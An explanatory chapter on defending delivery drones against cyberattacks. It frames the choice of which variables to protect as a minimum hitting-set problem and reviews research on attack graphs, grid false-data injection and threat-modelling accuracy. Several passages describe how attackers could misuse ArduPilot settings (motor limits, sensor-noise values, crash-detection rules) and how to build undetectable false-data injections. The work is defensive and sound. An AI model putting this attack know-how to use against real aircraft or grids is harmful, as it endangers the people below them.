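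Supply-chain attacks on drones are harder to document. Shrestha and colleagues cite reports of malicious software in drone manufacturing but describe no specific incident. A clearer example comes from ordinary computing. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor that a trusted volunteer had hidden in XZ Utils, compression software included in many Linux systems. Many robots also run Linux. If malicious code arrives in a signed update, the drone accepts the code as legitimate, so every value the code writes counts as having integrity.

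Ground stations are attractive targets because one station may control many aircraft. In 2011, a virus at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada recorded the keystrokes of pilots flying US Predator and Reaper drones. It spread on removable drives, and staff had trouble removing it. Shrestha and colleagues do not report that it altered any commands, but a recorded password could let an intruder act as the operator, and the drone would accept any command the intruder signed.

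These cases are too few and too varied to show how often attackers use each route. Several involve military aircraft or ordinary computers, and publicly known attacks are disproportionately ones that researchers chose to demonstrate.

### How valid inputs cause harm

An attacker may not need malicious code. Konapalli and colleagues studied whether legitimate commands could mislead ArduPilot, which they say runs on more than a million vehicles. They read the source code, traced commands through it in simulation, and reconstructed the equations that turn a command into motor speeds. They found four kinds of manipulation: sending commands, changing settings, falsifying sensor readings, and exploiting the rules for handling faults.

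The settings are the most useful part of their analysis for choosing variables, because many of them look harmless. For example, the autopilot keeps each motor command *u* between a lower and an upper limit:

*u*_sent = min(max(*u*, *u*_min), *u*_max).

Widening the limits lets the code pass on commands that can damage the motors or make the aircraft unstable, while narrowing them may leave the controller unable to correct for a gust of wind. As with `max_age`, a guard on the result would not detect either change, so the two limits belong on the list of critical variables.

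Another setting tells the estimator how noisy a sensor is. In one dimension, the estimator corrects its prediction by

*K* × (reading − prediction), where *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*).

*P* is the uncertainty of the prediction and *R* is the assumed noise of the sensor, both expressed as variances. If *P* and *R* are both 1, *K* is 0.5, so a ten-metre difference moves the estimate by five metres at the next reading. If somebody changes *R* to 99, *K* is 0.01 and the estimate moves by only ten centimetres. The drone then makes little use of a sensor that is working properly. Reducing *R* makes false readings move the estimate further. Both extremes are unsafe, so a defender has to protect the exact value or limit it to a narrow range.

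The rules for handling faults can also fail. ArduPilot declares a crash only if eight conditions hold together, which in symbols is

crash = *c*₁ ∧ *c*₂ ∧ … ∧ *c*₈.

A single false "no" among the eight conditions prevents the drone from declaring a crash, so every variable behind them matters if the drone relies on crash detection. A false declaration is harder to cause because all eight must be "yes" at once. Konapalli and colleagues contrast this approach with a more cautious one, in which software assumes a fault unless it has evidence that all is well. The cautious version would miss fewer crashes but raise more false alarms.

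Under a separate rule for a stalled processor, ArduPilot reduces the motors to minimum thrust and disarms the vehicle if the main control loop stops for more than two seconds while the motors are running. This is sensible on the ground, but a drone at 25 feet would fall on whatever was below it, whether a software bug or an attacker had caused the stall.

"Legitimate" is a debatable word for many of the commands in this analysis, which are valid only in format because the drone doesn't check who sent them. Requiring signatures would stop an outsider from sending them by radio, but not someone with a stolen key or an operator who makes a mistake. The drone therefore also needs limits on what a correctly signed command can do.

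Konapalli and colleagues say they validated their experiments in simulation and then on hardware, but report no success rates. They leave the scope and limits of the manipulations to future work. Their equations show how changing each setting could cause harm, but not how large the change would have to be or whether existing safeguards would intervene first.

### How precise are likelihood scores?

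Shrestha and colleagues scored each attack for likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (extremely improbable), and for severity, from 5 (minimal) to 1 (catastrophic). The definitions come from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If the likelihoods are rates per flight, a service with 6,000 flights a day can convert them into expected incidents:

| Likelihood | Rate | Expected incidents at 6,000 flights a day |
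|---|---|---|
| A, frequent | At least 1 in 1,000 | Six or more a day |
| B, probable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | From six a day to one every 17 days |
| C, remote | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | From one every 17 days to one every 4.6 years |
| D, extremely remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion | From one every 4.6 years to one every 457 years |
| E, extremely improbable | Less than 1 in a billion | Less than one every 457 years |

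Four students assigned the scores independently, based on the papers they had reviewed. If their scores differed by more than one point, the students discussed them with cybersecurity experts, including faculty members, to reach a consensus. The team then averaged the individual scores.

This procedure removes large disagreements, but the remaining estimates can still differ by a factor of up to 10,000. If one student chose B and another chose C, they would not have needed a discussion, even though B includes rates as high as 1 in 1,000 and C includes rates as low as 1 in 10 million. Even half a band in the middle of the scale is a factor of ten.

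The FAA's risk matrix combines likelihood and severity into an overall rating, so the effect of a one-point difference in likelihood depends on the severity. An attack with "major" severity is a high risk at likelihood B but a medium risk at C. A catastrophic attack is a high risk at every likelihood from A to D, so the students' disagreements would rarely change its rating. For the same reason, a defender can't use the rating to decide which catastrophic route to block first.

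A more basic weakness is that the FAA derived the likelihood bands from ten years of aviation data. Accidents such as engine failures happen at fairly steady rates, but attacks don't. An unknown flaw may cause no incidents for years and then many in the week after somebody publishes it. The students also worked from academic papers, so their scores may partly reflect how much researchers have written about an attack. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the FAA ratified the results, which gives them official standing but adds no new measurements.

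The scores are still useful for a first sorting. Before dropping unlikely routes, a defender should raise each score by one band and keep any route that returns to the list and could injure someone.

### Routes that no onboard variable can stop

Some realistic attacks succeed even if every critical variable is correct. In jamming, the most common example in the drone literature, an attacker drowns out the operator's commands, the satellite signals or both with radio noise. The drone can protect its last valid command but cannot receive a new one.

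*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) explains that a drone that loses its control link may hover, return home or make a forced landing, depending on how its autopilot is configured. That configuration is a critical variable. The survey also reports that most small drones use GPS as their only navigation source for returning home, so a drone that loses both GPS and its control link may be unable to return. Landing with the camera and height sensor would be better for the delivery drone, provided it can find clear ground.

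Jamming may have contributed to a fatal accident in South Korea in 2012, when an S-100 drone on a test flight crashed into its ground control vehicle, killing one person and injuring two. Shrestha and colleagues cite reports that the South Korean military was investigating whether North Korean interference with GPS caused the crash. Radios that switch rapidly between frequencies make jamming harder and are light enough for small drones, but Sharifi and colleagues warn that adaptive jammers can overcome them. They also note that researchers have no standard test for anti-jamming methods, which makes claims of resistance hard to compare.

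Protecting variables also cannot prevent theft. A person who catches the drone in a net can take the parcel even while the software records every value accurately. Protecting stored keys can still keep the thief from using this drone to attack others.

An authorised user with bad intent is the hardest attacker to stop, because the checks described so far exist to enforce that user's decisions. If the operator deliberately approves a release over a crowd, the signature is valid and the place, time and parcel all match. An independent check that the area is clear might prevent the release, unless the operator is also allowed to override it. Requiring a second person to approve an override helps only if the two are not working together.

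Governments face the same problem with privately owned drones. In *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, Rout and Kumar (2025) point out that manufacturers can load permanent no-fly zones in advance, but authorities also announce temporary ones, for example around large crowds. If a user ignores such a restriction, or an attacker takes over the drone, authorities have few ways to enforce it. A manufacturer could make the flight boundary harder to change, but an owner can still replace the software or build a drone that has no boundary.

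A defender should keep these routes on the list and mark them as ones that onboard protection can't address. Each needs some other measure. For example, a flight path that avoids crowds makes a drone forced down by jamming less likely to land on anyone.

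## How is the smallest covering set calculated?

Once a defender has listed the attack routes and the variables that could be protected to block each one, finding the smallest or cheapest covering set is a standard mathematical problem called the minimum hitting set. The chosen set must "hit" every route's list by including at least one variable from it. People can solve small cases by hand and computers can solve many large ones, but no known method is fast in every case.

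### Seven routes for the delivery drone

Suppose a review of the published catalogues leaves the delivery drone with seven realistic routes. The defender can choose which of four variables to protect: the release authorisation (A), the position estimate (P), the mission record (M) and the "area clear" classification (C). Each letter also covers everything needed to protect that variable, so P includes independent sensors and a signed copy of the flight boundary, which follows the planned route closely.

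| Route | Stopped by protecting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forged release command | A | The operator's signature does not verify |
| 2. Replayed release command | A or M | The authorisation counts as used; the record shows a finished mission |
| 3. Altered mission file | A or M | The authorisation names a different place; the file does not match the protected record |
| 4. Changed flight boundary | P or M | The software uses the signed boundary; the boundary is part of the protected record |
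| 5. Corrupted navigation memory | P or M | The drone leaves the signed boundary; its next waypoint does not fit the protected destination |
| 6. False satellite signals | P | Independent sensors disagree with the satellite position |
| 7. Person hidden from the camera | C | A thermal camera still detects the person |

The table assumes that each protection always works, which no real check does.

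Only A stops route 1, only P stops route 6, and only C stops route 7, so every covering set must contain all three. Together they also stop routes 2 to 5. The smallest covering set is therefore {A, P, C}, and M does not need to be protected. A reviewer can confirm that no smaller set works by checking only routes 1, 6 and 7, since each requires a different variable.

Small changes to the table can change this answer. If the authorisation contained only the words "release permitted", A would not stop route 3, and the minimum would include all four variables. If the protection for P only compared the estimate with a stored copy, nothing would stop route 6, and no covering set would exist. The defender should therefore record the reason for each entry and take the most care when checking the entries that decide the result.

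### The problem as an integer programme

For longer lists, the defender can give the problem to a solver. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the defender protects variable *v* and 0 otherwise, and let *c*ᵥ be the cost of protecting it. The solver has to

minimise Σ *c*ᵥ*x*ᵥ, subject to Σ *x*ᵥ ≥ 1 for every route *r*, where the second sum runs over the variables in *V*(*r*).

This is an integer programme, an optimisation problem with linear formulas and whole-number variables. For the drone, the constraints are

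*x*_A ≥ 1 (route 1)
*x*_A + *x*_M ≥ 1 (routes 2 and 3)
*x*_P + *x*_M ≥ 1 (routes 4 and 5)
*x*_P ≥ 1 (route 6)
*x*_C ≥ 1 (route 7).

Solvers usually start by allowing fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. Suppose that three routes have the lists {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, and that all variables have equal weight. Giving each variable a value of one half satisfies every constraint, with a total of 1.5. A variable can't be half protected, but no real covering set can have a lower total. The solver then tries 0 (unprotected) and 1 (protected) for individual variables and discards any branch that cannot improve on the best set so far. In this example, the smallest covering set has two variables.

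If the solver runs out of time, it can still report the best set it has found and a lower bound on the minimum total weight. If that set has a total weight of 21 and the bound is 20, a longer search could reduce the weight by at most 1.

The same programme can handle protections that depend on each other. For example, the authorisation and the "area clear" label both need a correct clock. The defender can add *x*_A ≤ *x*_clock and *x*_C ≤ *x*_clock, so that choosing either protection also selects the clock, whose cost is counted only once. If protecting A costs three units, C four and the clock two, protecting all three costs nine units. Including the clock in the cost of both A and C would give eleven.

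### The greedy shortcut

Trying every set works for four candidates, which have only 16 combinations. Sixty-four candidates have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 585 years. Solvers can avoid most of this work, but not always. The yes-or-no version of the minimum hitting set problem, which asks whether there is a covering set with at most *K* members, is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed set, but nobody has found an algorithm that quickly answers the question for every list. Most computer scientists believe that none exists.

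A greedy algorithm is much faster. It repeatedly picks the variable that stops the most remaining routes. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing use it to select defences for computer networks.

On the drone, the algorithm picks M first because M stops four routes and no other variable stops more than three. Routes 1, 6 and 7 remain, and each needs a different variable, so the algorithm selects all four variables. It never removes M, although A and P make it unnecessary.

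A final pass that removes unnecessary variables would correct this mistake, but it does not always help. Suppose 14 routes are arranged in two rows of seven. One variable stops the top row and another stops the bottom row, so two variables are enough. Three other variables stop the first four columns (eight routes), the next two columns (four routes) and the last column (two routes). The algorithm first picks the variable that stops eight routes, because each row variable stops only seven. It then picks the one that stops four, because each row has three routes left, and finally the one that stops two, because each row has one left. The resulting set of three is minimal, because dropping any variable would reopen a route, but it is not the smallest possible.

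The error has a limit. If no variable stops more than *d* routes, the greedy set is at most

*H*(*d*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d*

times as large as the minimum. This sum, called a harmonic number, grows slowly: *H*(4) is about 2.08 and *H*(100) about 5.19.

The limit follows from dividing each chosen variable into equal shares, one for each route it newly stops. M stops four routes, so each gets a quarter. If a variable in the minimum set stops *d* routes, it could still stop all *d* just before the algorithm stops the first of them. The algorithm's choice must stop at least as many, so the first route gets at most 1/*d*. The next gets at most 1/(*d* − 1), and so on, up to 1 for the last. Together these routes get at most *H*(*d*). This is true of every variable in the minimum set, so with *d* as the largest number of routes any one variable stops, the algorithm chooses at most *H*(*d*)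 times as many variables as the minimum set contains.

When costs are unequal, the algorithm picks the variable with the lowest cost per newly stopped route, and the same argument gives the same limit. For the drone, the limit is six variables, which is no help because there are only four candidates. The greedy algorithm is most useful for very long lists, or for giving an exact solver a reasonable starting set.

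### When protections have different costs

Costs affect the choice only if the defender has alternatives. There are none for the delivery drone, because each of A, P and C is the only protection against some route, so {A, P, C} is the cheapest covering set whatever the prices.

A warehouse drone with no satellite receiver would not have route 6, so either P or M could stop the routes that remain after the defender has chosen A and C. If protecting P costs six units and protecting M costs two, the cheapest set is {A, M, C}. If somebody later adds a satellite receiver, route 6 returns and the defender has to recalculate.

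The drawbacks of protecting variables, such as false alarms, extra weight and computing time, can be difficult to express in one unit. The defender can instead minimise one drawback and limit the others, which avoids having to decide how many false alarms equal a gram of extra weight. For example, the solver could look for the set with the fewest false alarms among those whose checks take no more than 0.3 milliseconds per control cycle.

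Sometimes no covering set fits within the limits. If the drone could have only two protections, A and P would stop the most routes, six out of seven. But they would leave open the route in which the camera misses a person, which is probably the most likely to injure somebody. A better programme would require the solver to stop every route that could cause injury, and then as many others as possible.

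### Generating the routes from a model

The person who wrote the list of seven routes may have missed some. Jha, Sheyner and Wing generate the routes from a model of a computer network. The model records which services are running, which machines can communicate and what access the intruder has. Each elementary attack has preconditions, which must hold before the intruder can use it, and effects, which change the model.

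A model checker then examines every state the model can reach. It keeps the states from which the intruder can achieve the goal and connects them into an attack graph, where each path from start to goal is one successful attack. The graph contains every attack possible in the model, but the model can be incomplete.

Jha, Sheyner and Wing consider drawing attack graphs by hand impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Their first example has two target machines and four kinds of elementary attack. When they added two more machines, four more kinds of attack, several vulnerabilities and more flexible firewall settings, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. A defender could adapt the method to a drone by recording the mode, the authorisation and which variables an intruder has already changed.

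A graph can also describe far more routes than a table can hold. If an attack has 20 optional steps, a small graph represents more than a million combinations. The greedy algorithm can work directly on the graph, without listing the combinations, if the graph has no loops and no path uses the same attack twice.

Checking a proposed set of defences is simple even on a large graph. A program deletes every attack that the defences prevent, then tests whether any path to the goal remains. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

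Jha, Sheyner and Wing find a small set of defences in two stages. They first look for the fewest elementary attacks whose removal would stop the intruder, then for the fewest security measures that would remove those attacks. This can miss a smaller set of measures. Suppose removing attacks 1 and 2 would stop the intruder, and so would removing attacks 3, 4 and 5. The first stage picks attacks 1 and 2 because there are fewer of them. If each needs its own measure, the result is two measures, even if a single measure would have removed attacks 3, 4 and 5. The drone's table avoids this problem because it matches routes directly to protections.

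### The attacker's cheapest set

*Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (Barrère, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) uses an AND/OR graph to show which sensors, software and actuators a system needs in order to work, whereas attack graphs follow an intruder's steps. A component that depends on an AND node needs all of the node's inputs, while one that depends on an OR node needs at least one. Each component also has a number representing the effort an attacker would need to disable it.

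A small example comes from Barrère, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019*. An actuator *u* needs a controller *k*. The controller needs a second program, *g*, together with a reading from either of two sensors, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The actuator works if

*u* ∧ *k* ∧ ((*s*₁ ∧ *g*) ∨ (*g* ∧ *s*₂)).

Disabling either sensor costs two units, *g* costs five and *k* costs ten. Nobody can disable *u* directly, so its cost is infinite.

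The attacker wants the formula to be false, so the software negates it and rewrites the result as a list of clauses, adding extra variables to keep the list from growing exponentially. A solver treats the list as a weighted partial MaxSAT problem, in which some clauses must be true and others may be false, each with a penalty equal to its weight. The compulsory clauses require the actuator to stop working. Each optional clause states that one component still works, and its weight represents the resources an attacker needs to disable that component. The solver minimises the total penalty to find the attack that needs the fewest resources, which is to disable both sensors for a total of four units.

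This answer is not a covering set. If the defender protected one of the sensors, the attacker's cost would only rise from four units to five, because the next cheapest attack is to disable *g*. To rule out every attack in the model, the defender has to protect at least one component in each set of components whose loss could disable the actuator.

The defender can find the smallest such set by alternating between two calculations. The MaxSAT solver finds the cheapest attack that avoids the protected components, and the hitting-set solver finds the smallest set that stops all the attacks found so far:

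| Round | Cheapest remaining attack | Cost to the attacker | Smallest set that stops the attacks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both sensors | 4 | *s*₁ |
| 2 | *g* | 5 | *s*₁, *g* |
| 3 | *k* | 10 | *s*₁, *g*, *k* |
| 4 | None | – | *s*₁, *g*, *k* |

The final set is a minimum because protecting any smaller set would leave at least one attack in the table possible. It has three members, although the easiest attack involves only two components.

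Barrère and colleagues suggest a similar loop for improving security, but each round secures every component in the cheapest attack. In one example, the loop identified nine components in five rounds. A covering set needs only one component from each attack, so it can be smaller.

Their formula describes a loss of function, such as a pump that no longer responds. Most of the harms in the delivery drone example are unwanted actions, so the drone's defender would start with a formula for the harm itself. For the earlier fault tree with two cameras, the smallest covering set contains the winch command, the height estimate and one of the camera labels.

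A program tracing dependencies around a control loop in the graph would never finish without a stopping rule. Barrère and colleagues' software therefore records the nodes it has visited and does not expand them again on the same path.

### Two studies of a water network

Barrère and colleagues applied their method to part of a realistic water network, in which a pump fills a tank at a higher elevation. One controller reads the tank's water level and signals a second controller, which switches the pump on and off. They based the attack costs on how water operators physically protect their equipment, and assumed nobody could compromise the second controller or the pump's switch.

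The lowest-cost way to disrupt the pump, at five units, was to disable the sensor that measures its flow. This was a less obvious target than the tank's level sensor, which attackers typically choose when they want to cause flooding. The team then modelled a version with more sensors and software that could estimate a missing reading from the others. The attacker now had to disable both the flow sensor and a pressure sensor, at a cost of 11 units.

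These costs apply only if the attacker has to defeat each component's protection separately. If two sensors stand behind the same fence, the attacker has to get past it only once. *Assessing Cyber-Physical Security in Industrial Control Systems* (Barrère, Hankin et al., 2019) extends the method to shared protection. In its small example, a fence with a cost of three units surrounds two sensors, one of which also has an alarm with a cost of two. The total cost of compromising both sensors is five units, but counting the fence twice would give eight.

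In this second study, the team calculated new difficulty scores for attacks on the same kind of water network. They rated the skill, tools and time needed to defeat each protection from 1 to 3, then multiplied the three ratings. The easiest target was now the software that reads the tank level, with a score of 6. The flow sensor, previously the weakest component, scored 22. Adding redundancy raised the score of the easiest attack to 15, and that attack again involved different components from those in the first study.

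The exact solution therefore depends heavily on rough estimates. Multiplying the ratings also exaggerates small disagreements. If two people rate the skill needed as 1 and 2, one total will be twice the other. A defender should repeat the calculation with different costs and see which components keep appearing. The covering set is less sensitive to these estimates because it has to stop high-cost attacks as well as low-cost ones. Attack costs affect it only if the defender decides to ignore attacks above a certain cost.

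The calculations are fast enough for large models. On a 2014 laptop, finding the easiest attack took about 3 seconds on average for graphs with 10,000 nodes and about 15 seconds for graphs with 20,000. Barrère and colleagues later published a benchmark of 80 graphs with between 5,000 and 20,000 nodes, each of which took between 0.8 and 8.4 seconds on a newer laptop. The slowest graph had 15,000 nodes, so size alone did not determine the time.

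These times come from randomly generated graphs, many of which may have been easy to solve. In 38 of the 80 graphs, the easiest attack involved a single component, although in one it involved 27. The dependencies in an autopilot could be more complex. Each run finds only one attack, and a defender who wants a covering set may need to find many. Two hundred rounds at five seconds each would take about 17 minutes, plus the time for the hitting-set calculations. That is acceptable for work done before the drone flies.

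### Which measurements to protect on a power grid

Power engineers have studied a related problem in which the attacks follow from equations, so nobody has to list them. A control centre estimates the state of a transmission grid from many meter readings. Cui, Han and colleagues (2012) describe the usual simplified model,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *x* is the list of *N* state values, *z* is the list of readings, *e* is noise, and the matrix *H* describes how the readings depend on the state. The control centre looks for bad data by comparing the readings with those that its estimated state would produce.

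An attacker who knows *H* can choose a false change *b* in the state and add *Hb* to the readings. The result is

*z* + *Hb* = *H*(*x* + *b*) + *e*,

which looks exactly like a grid in the state *x* + *b*. The estimate is wrong, but the differences between readings and predictions have not changed, so the test does not detect the attack.

Suppose the defender secures some of the meters, and let *H*_S contain their rows of the matrix. The attacker cannot change these readings, so a hidden attack must satisfy *H*_S*b* = 0. If the secured readings determine all *N* state values, the only solution is *b* = 0, which means there is no attack. Otherwise, a nonzero solution exists and the attacker can use it. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) reached this result in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, which shows that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary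 and sufficient for detecting these attacks.

As a simple example, let *h* be the delivery drone's height above sea level and *g* the height of the ground below it. A barometer measures *h*, a rangefinder measures *h* − *g*, and a stored map supplies *g*. If an attacker falsifies only one of these values, the three no longer agree. A hidden attack must therefore change at least two, and changing any two is enough. The defender must protect at least one value from each of the three possible pairs, so any two of the values form a minimum covering set.

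Finding the cheapest complete protection for the grid is easier than the general hitting-set problem because a greedy method always gives the best answer. An engineer can go through the meters from the cheapest to protect to the most expensive, keeping each one whose reading could not be calculated from those already kept.

Choosing which meters to protect is hard when the operator cannot afford *N* secure meters. Kim and Poor (2011), in *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids*, describe the choice as a high-complexity combinatorial problem and propose a greedy algorithm. Cui and colleagues, including Kim and Poor, explain how it works. The operator sets the minimum number of meters that any hidden attack should have to control. The algorithm simulates an attack on each state value, counts how often each meter appears in attacks that need fewer than that number,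 and protects the meter with the highest count. It repeats this until every simulated attack needs at least that many meters.

Cui and colleagues tested the algorithm on standard models of power grids. On one with 57 connection points, protecting 25% of the measurements forced the attacker to control at least 15 meters, five times as many as with no protection. Protecting the first 10% helped little, probably because many state values affect only a few meters, so each protected meter helps protect only a few of those values. A defender who judged the plan by its first few protections might wrongly abandon it.

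The figure of 15 may be too high because the algorithm simulates attacks with an approximate method, which does not always find the attack that needs the fewest meters. The protected set may also be larger than necessary, because the greedy algorithm can miss the best choice. Cui and colleagues ran it three times for each target, choosing randomly between equally good meters, and kept the smallest set. The linear model also poorly describes a drone in rapid flight, where the relationship between the readings and the state keeps changing.

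### Giving each route a second barrier

A minimum covering set can leave a single protection between an attacker and a harm. To allow for a failure, the defender can require two protections for a route by changing its constraint to

Σ *x*ᵥ ≥ 2.

More generally, if the set contains *k* + 1 protections against a route, any *k* of them can fail and the route will still be blocked.

No choice of protections can meet this requirement for every route in the delivery drone's table, because routes 1, 6 and 7 each have only one possible protection. Adding M to {A, P, C} gives routes 2 to 5 a second protection. The greedy algorithm's four variables are a poor answer if the defender wants the smallest set, but a reasonable one if protecting M takes few resources and the defender wants some redundancy.

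The other three routes need new protections. The coded winch lock mentioned earlier could guard against a forged command. It could also guard against false satellite signals by requiring a signal from a short-range radio beacon at the delivery point. If the position check already uses that beacon, the lock adds no new evidence and should not count as a second barrier on that route. A proximity sensor on the tether could stop the winch when a person is hidden from the cameras. The defender may decide to require two barriers only for routes that could injure someone.

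Barriers that look separate can also share a weakness, like the two sensors behind one fence. Suppose the software uses the same public key to verify the authorisation, the mission record and the signed boundary. An intruder who replaced this key could sign false versions of all three. Routes 2 and 3 would then lose both of their barriers, A and M, although the solver had counted them as separate.

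The defender can deal with this by adding "replaced public key" to the table as an eighth route. A and M cannot stop it, because both rely on the key. A separate protection could stop it, such as keeping the key in memory that the flight software cannot write to. The operator would then need a secure way to replace the key after a genuine leak, and that procedure could open another route.

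## How is coverage tested, and what does a coverage figure prove?

The set {A, P, C} stops all seven of the delivery drone's listed routes, so a defender could report its coverage as 100%. That figure depends on three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What it means for the drone | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The list of seven leaves out no realistic route | Compare independently written lists; try the method on systems with known flaws |
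| Blocking | Every listed route depends on a protected variable, and the software acts on its value | Model checking, fuzzing |
| Strength | Each protection works against somebody who is trying to defeat it | Fault injection, red-team trials |

Strong evidence for one claim does not make up for weak evidence for another. For example, an unforgeable signature gives no protection on a route where the software never checks it.

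### How many threats do trained people miss?

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students analyse an online newspaper system with STRIDE. The students worked in teams, used a published catalogue of threats and had about ten days. In the first two years, ten teams identified an average of 21.1 correct threats each and missed 38.7. The average team found 36% of the threats that applied, and 81% of the threats it reported were correct. In the third year, four teams analysed a version that already had some security controls, and these percentages fell to 31% and 76%.

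The average is higher than most teams' results because one team found 53 of 55 threats. That team also reported 15 incorrect threats, more than any other team. The other nine found 29% on average. Teams that spent longer did not find noticeably more, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

Professionals might do better than students, but these students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most. A more serious limit is that Scandariato and colleagues counted misses against the catalogue, so a threat it omitted counted as neither found nor overlooked. The figures therefore show how thoroughly people apply a list they already have, and people probably find a smaller share of all real threats.

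The order of the work also affects which threats people find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who considered it last. The group that considered risk last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. For the delivery drone, this suggests starting with the routes that could injure somebody.

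### Can language models fill the gaps?

Language models write long lists of threats quickly, but they have not been reliable in published tests. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools based on language models with lists by human novices and experts. The tools did poorly overall, and worst on the threats that experts had identified. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on threats to 5G networks. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough to be reliable.

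Models also tend to overlook what one threat makes possible later. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reports that almost all the models it tested classified eavesdropping on a network link only as a loss of confidential information, although the 5G standards body also lists spoofing and tampering as possible results. On the delivery drone, a similar omission could hide an attack in which an intruder reads a secret one day and uses it to forge a command the next. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), which covers forestry machines and drones, describes a related problem in which the tool tied each threat to a single machine, although the same attack can affect connected machines.

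*GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight language models could reconstruct four published attacks on cars, including the 2015 attack on the Jeep Cherokee. For each test, the researchers removed the attack from the models' reference database and withheld the vehicle's name. Over 320 runs, the models at least partly identified the attacker's entry point 95% of the time and the final effect on the vehicle 98.8% of the time. They succeeded only 15% of the time in identifying the step in which the attacker gets code to run, because that step depended on details of the particular vehicle's software.

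A defender who knows only where a route begins and ends does not know which variables it changes on the way, so cannot work out which protections would stop it. The high figures may also be inflated. The models did about as well without the database, so they may have remembered these well-known attacks from their training, and one of the eight models scored all the answers, including its own. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need information about a machine's software to work out how an attack would pass through it.

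### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many of a second catch have marks. Defenders can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to attack routes. Suppose two teams work separately. One lists 20 routes, the other lists 15, and 10 routes appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 routes, which suggests that it finds about two thirds of all routes. Its 20 routes would then be two thirds of the total, so the total would be 30. In general, the estimate is

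*N̂* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of shared entries. The merged list has 25 routes, so about five are still missing. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the teams had shared eight routes, it would have been 37.5, and if they had shared 12, it would have been 25. The teams also have to agree on when two entries describe the same route, because splitting one shared route into two different ones reduces *m*.

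The formula assumes that finding a route is no easier for one team because the other has found it. In practice, some routes are obvious and others are obscure to everybody. Suppose there are 40 routes, and each team finds 90% of the 20 obvious ones and 10% of the 20 obscure ones. Each team can expect to list 20 routes, and they will share about

20 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.1² = 16.4.

The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24.4. The merged list contains 23.6 routes on average, so fewer than one seems to be missing, when in fact about 16 are. A covering set that stopped every route on the merged list would have a measured coverage of 100%, but the list would include only 59% of the real routes. The set might also stop some unlisted routes that happen to pass through the same variables.

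Routes that neither team can recognise do not affect the calculation. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compared three threat-modelling methods with a published list of ten main risks for language-model applications. None of the three covered one of the listed risks, the leak of a model's hidden instructions. Two teams that use the same language model are also likely to miss the same routes. A model that checks another model's work is likely to miss what the other missed, a limitation that *ThreatForest* (2026) acknowledges in its own evaluation.

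Defenders can make the teams more independent by giving them different sources, such as a hazard analysis for one and the source code for the other. The teams then find more routes, but their lists may also overlap less, which would make the estimate too high. An overestimate is still safer than an underestimate, which could lead defenders to stop looking too soon.

Another approach is to test the method on a system with known flaws. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* recommends this because expert reference lists can also be incomplete. A drone team could put repaired flaws back into a copy of the software and count how many the analysts find. The result applies to similar flaws and may be too optimistic for new kinds.

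### Does the software act on the protected values?

Model checking can test the blocking claim as well as generate attack routes. If the winch logic depends on 20 yes-or-no values, there are at most 1,048,576 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. The defender specifies a rule, such as "the winch never runs without a valid authorisation". The checker either confirms the rule or returns a sequence of steps that breaks it, for example one in which the authorisation expires after the permission check but before the winch starts. A confirmation proves the rule only for the model, and real firmware also has continuous values, delays and code that the modeller may have misunderstood.

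*Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) runs real autopilot software in simulation and makes its sensors fail, so it needs no separate model. A drone with seven sensors has 127 combinations of failed sensors, and if failures can occur at a thousand moments a second, each second of flight has more than 100,000 possible cases. Avis starts with failures around changes of mode, such as from flying to landing, because developers often write failure-handling code with one mode in mind. In one simulation, a drone running ArduPilot lost its motion sensors near the end of a landing, tried to fly home by satellite navigation and crashed, because satellite navigation measures height too imprecisely for that manoeuvre so close to the ground.

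Avis found ten previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, two of which the developers had confirmed. It also found all five known bugs that the team had put back into the software, while an earlier statistical method found none. However, Avis simulated only sensors that stop working and report that they have failed, in an environment without obstacles or bad weather. Its results help show how a drone handles jamming, but not whether P would stop false satellite signals.

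Fuzzing covers a wider range of inputs. A fuzzer runs a program thousands of times with generated inputs and checks for wrong behaviour, so it needs a rule that defines what is wrong. Most fuzzers check for program crashes, but an autopilot can fly into a forbidden area while its software runs normally. PGFuzz, an earlier tool for drones, therefore checks behaviour against policies that experts write by hand, and it can find only violations of those policies.

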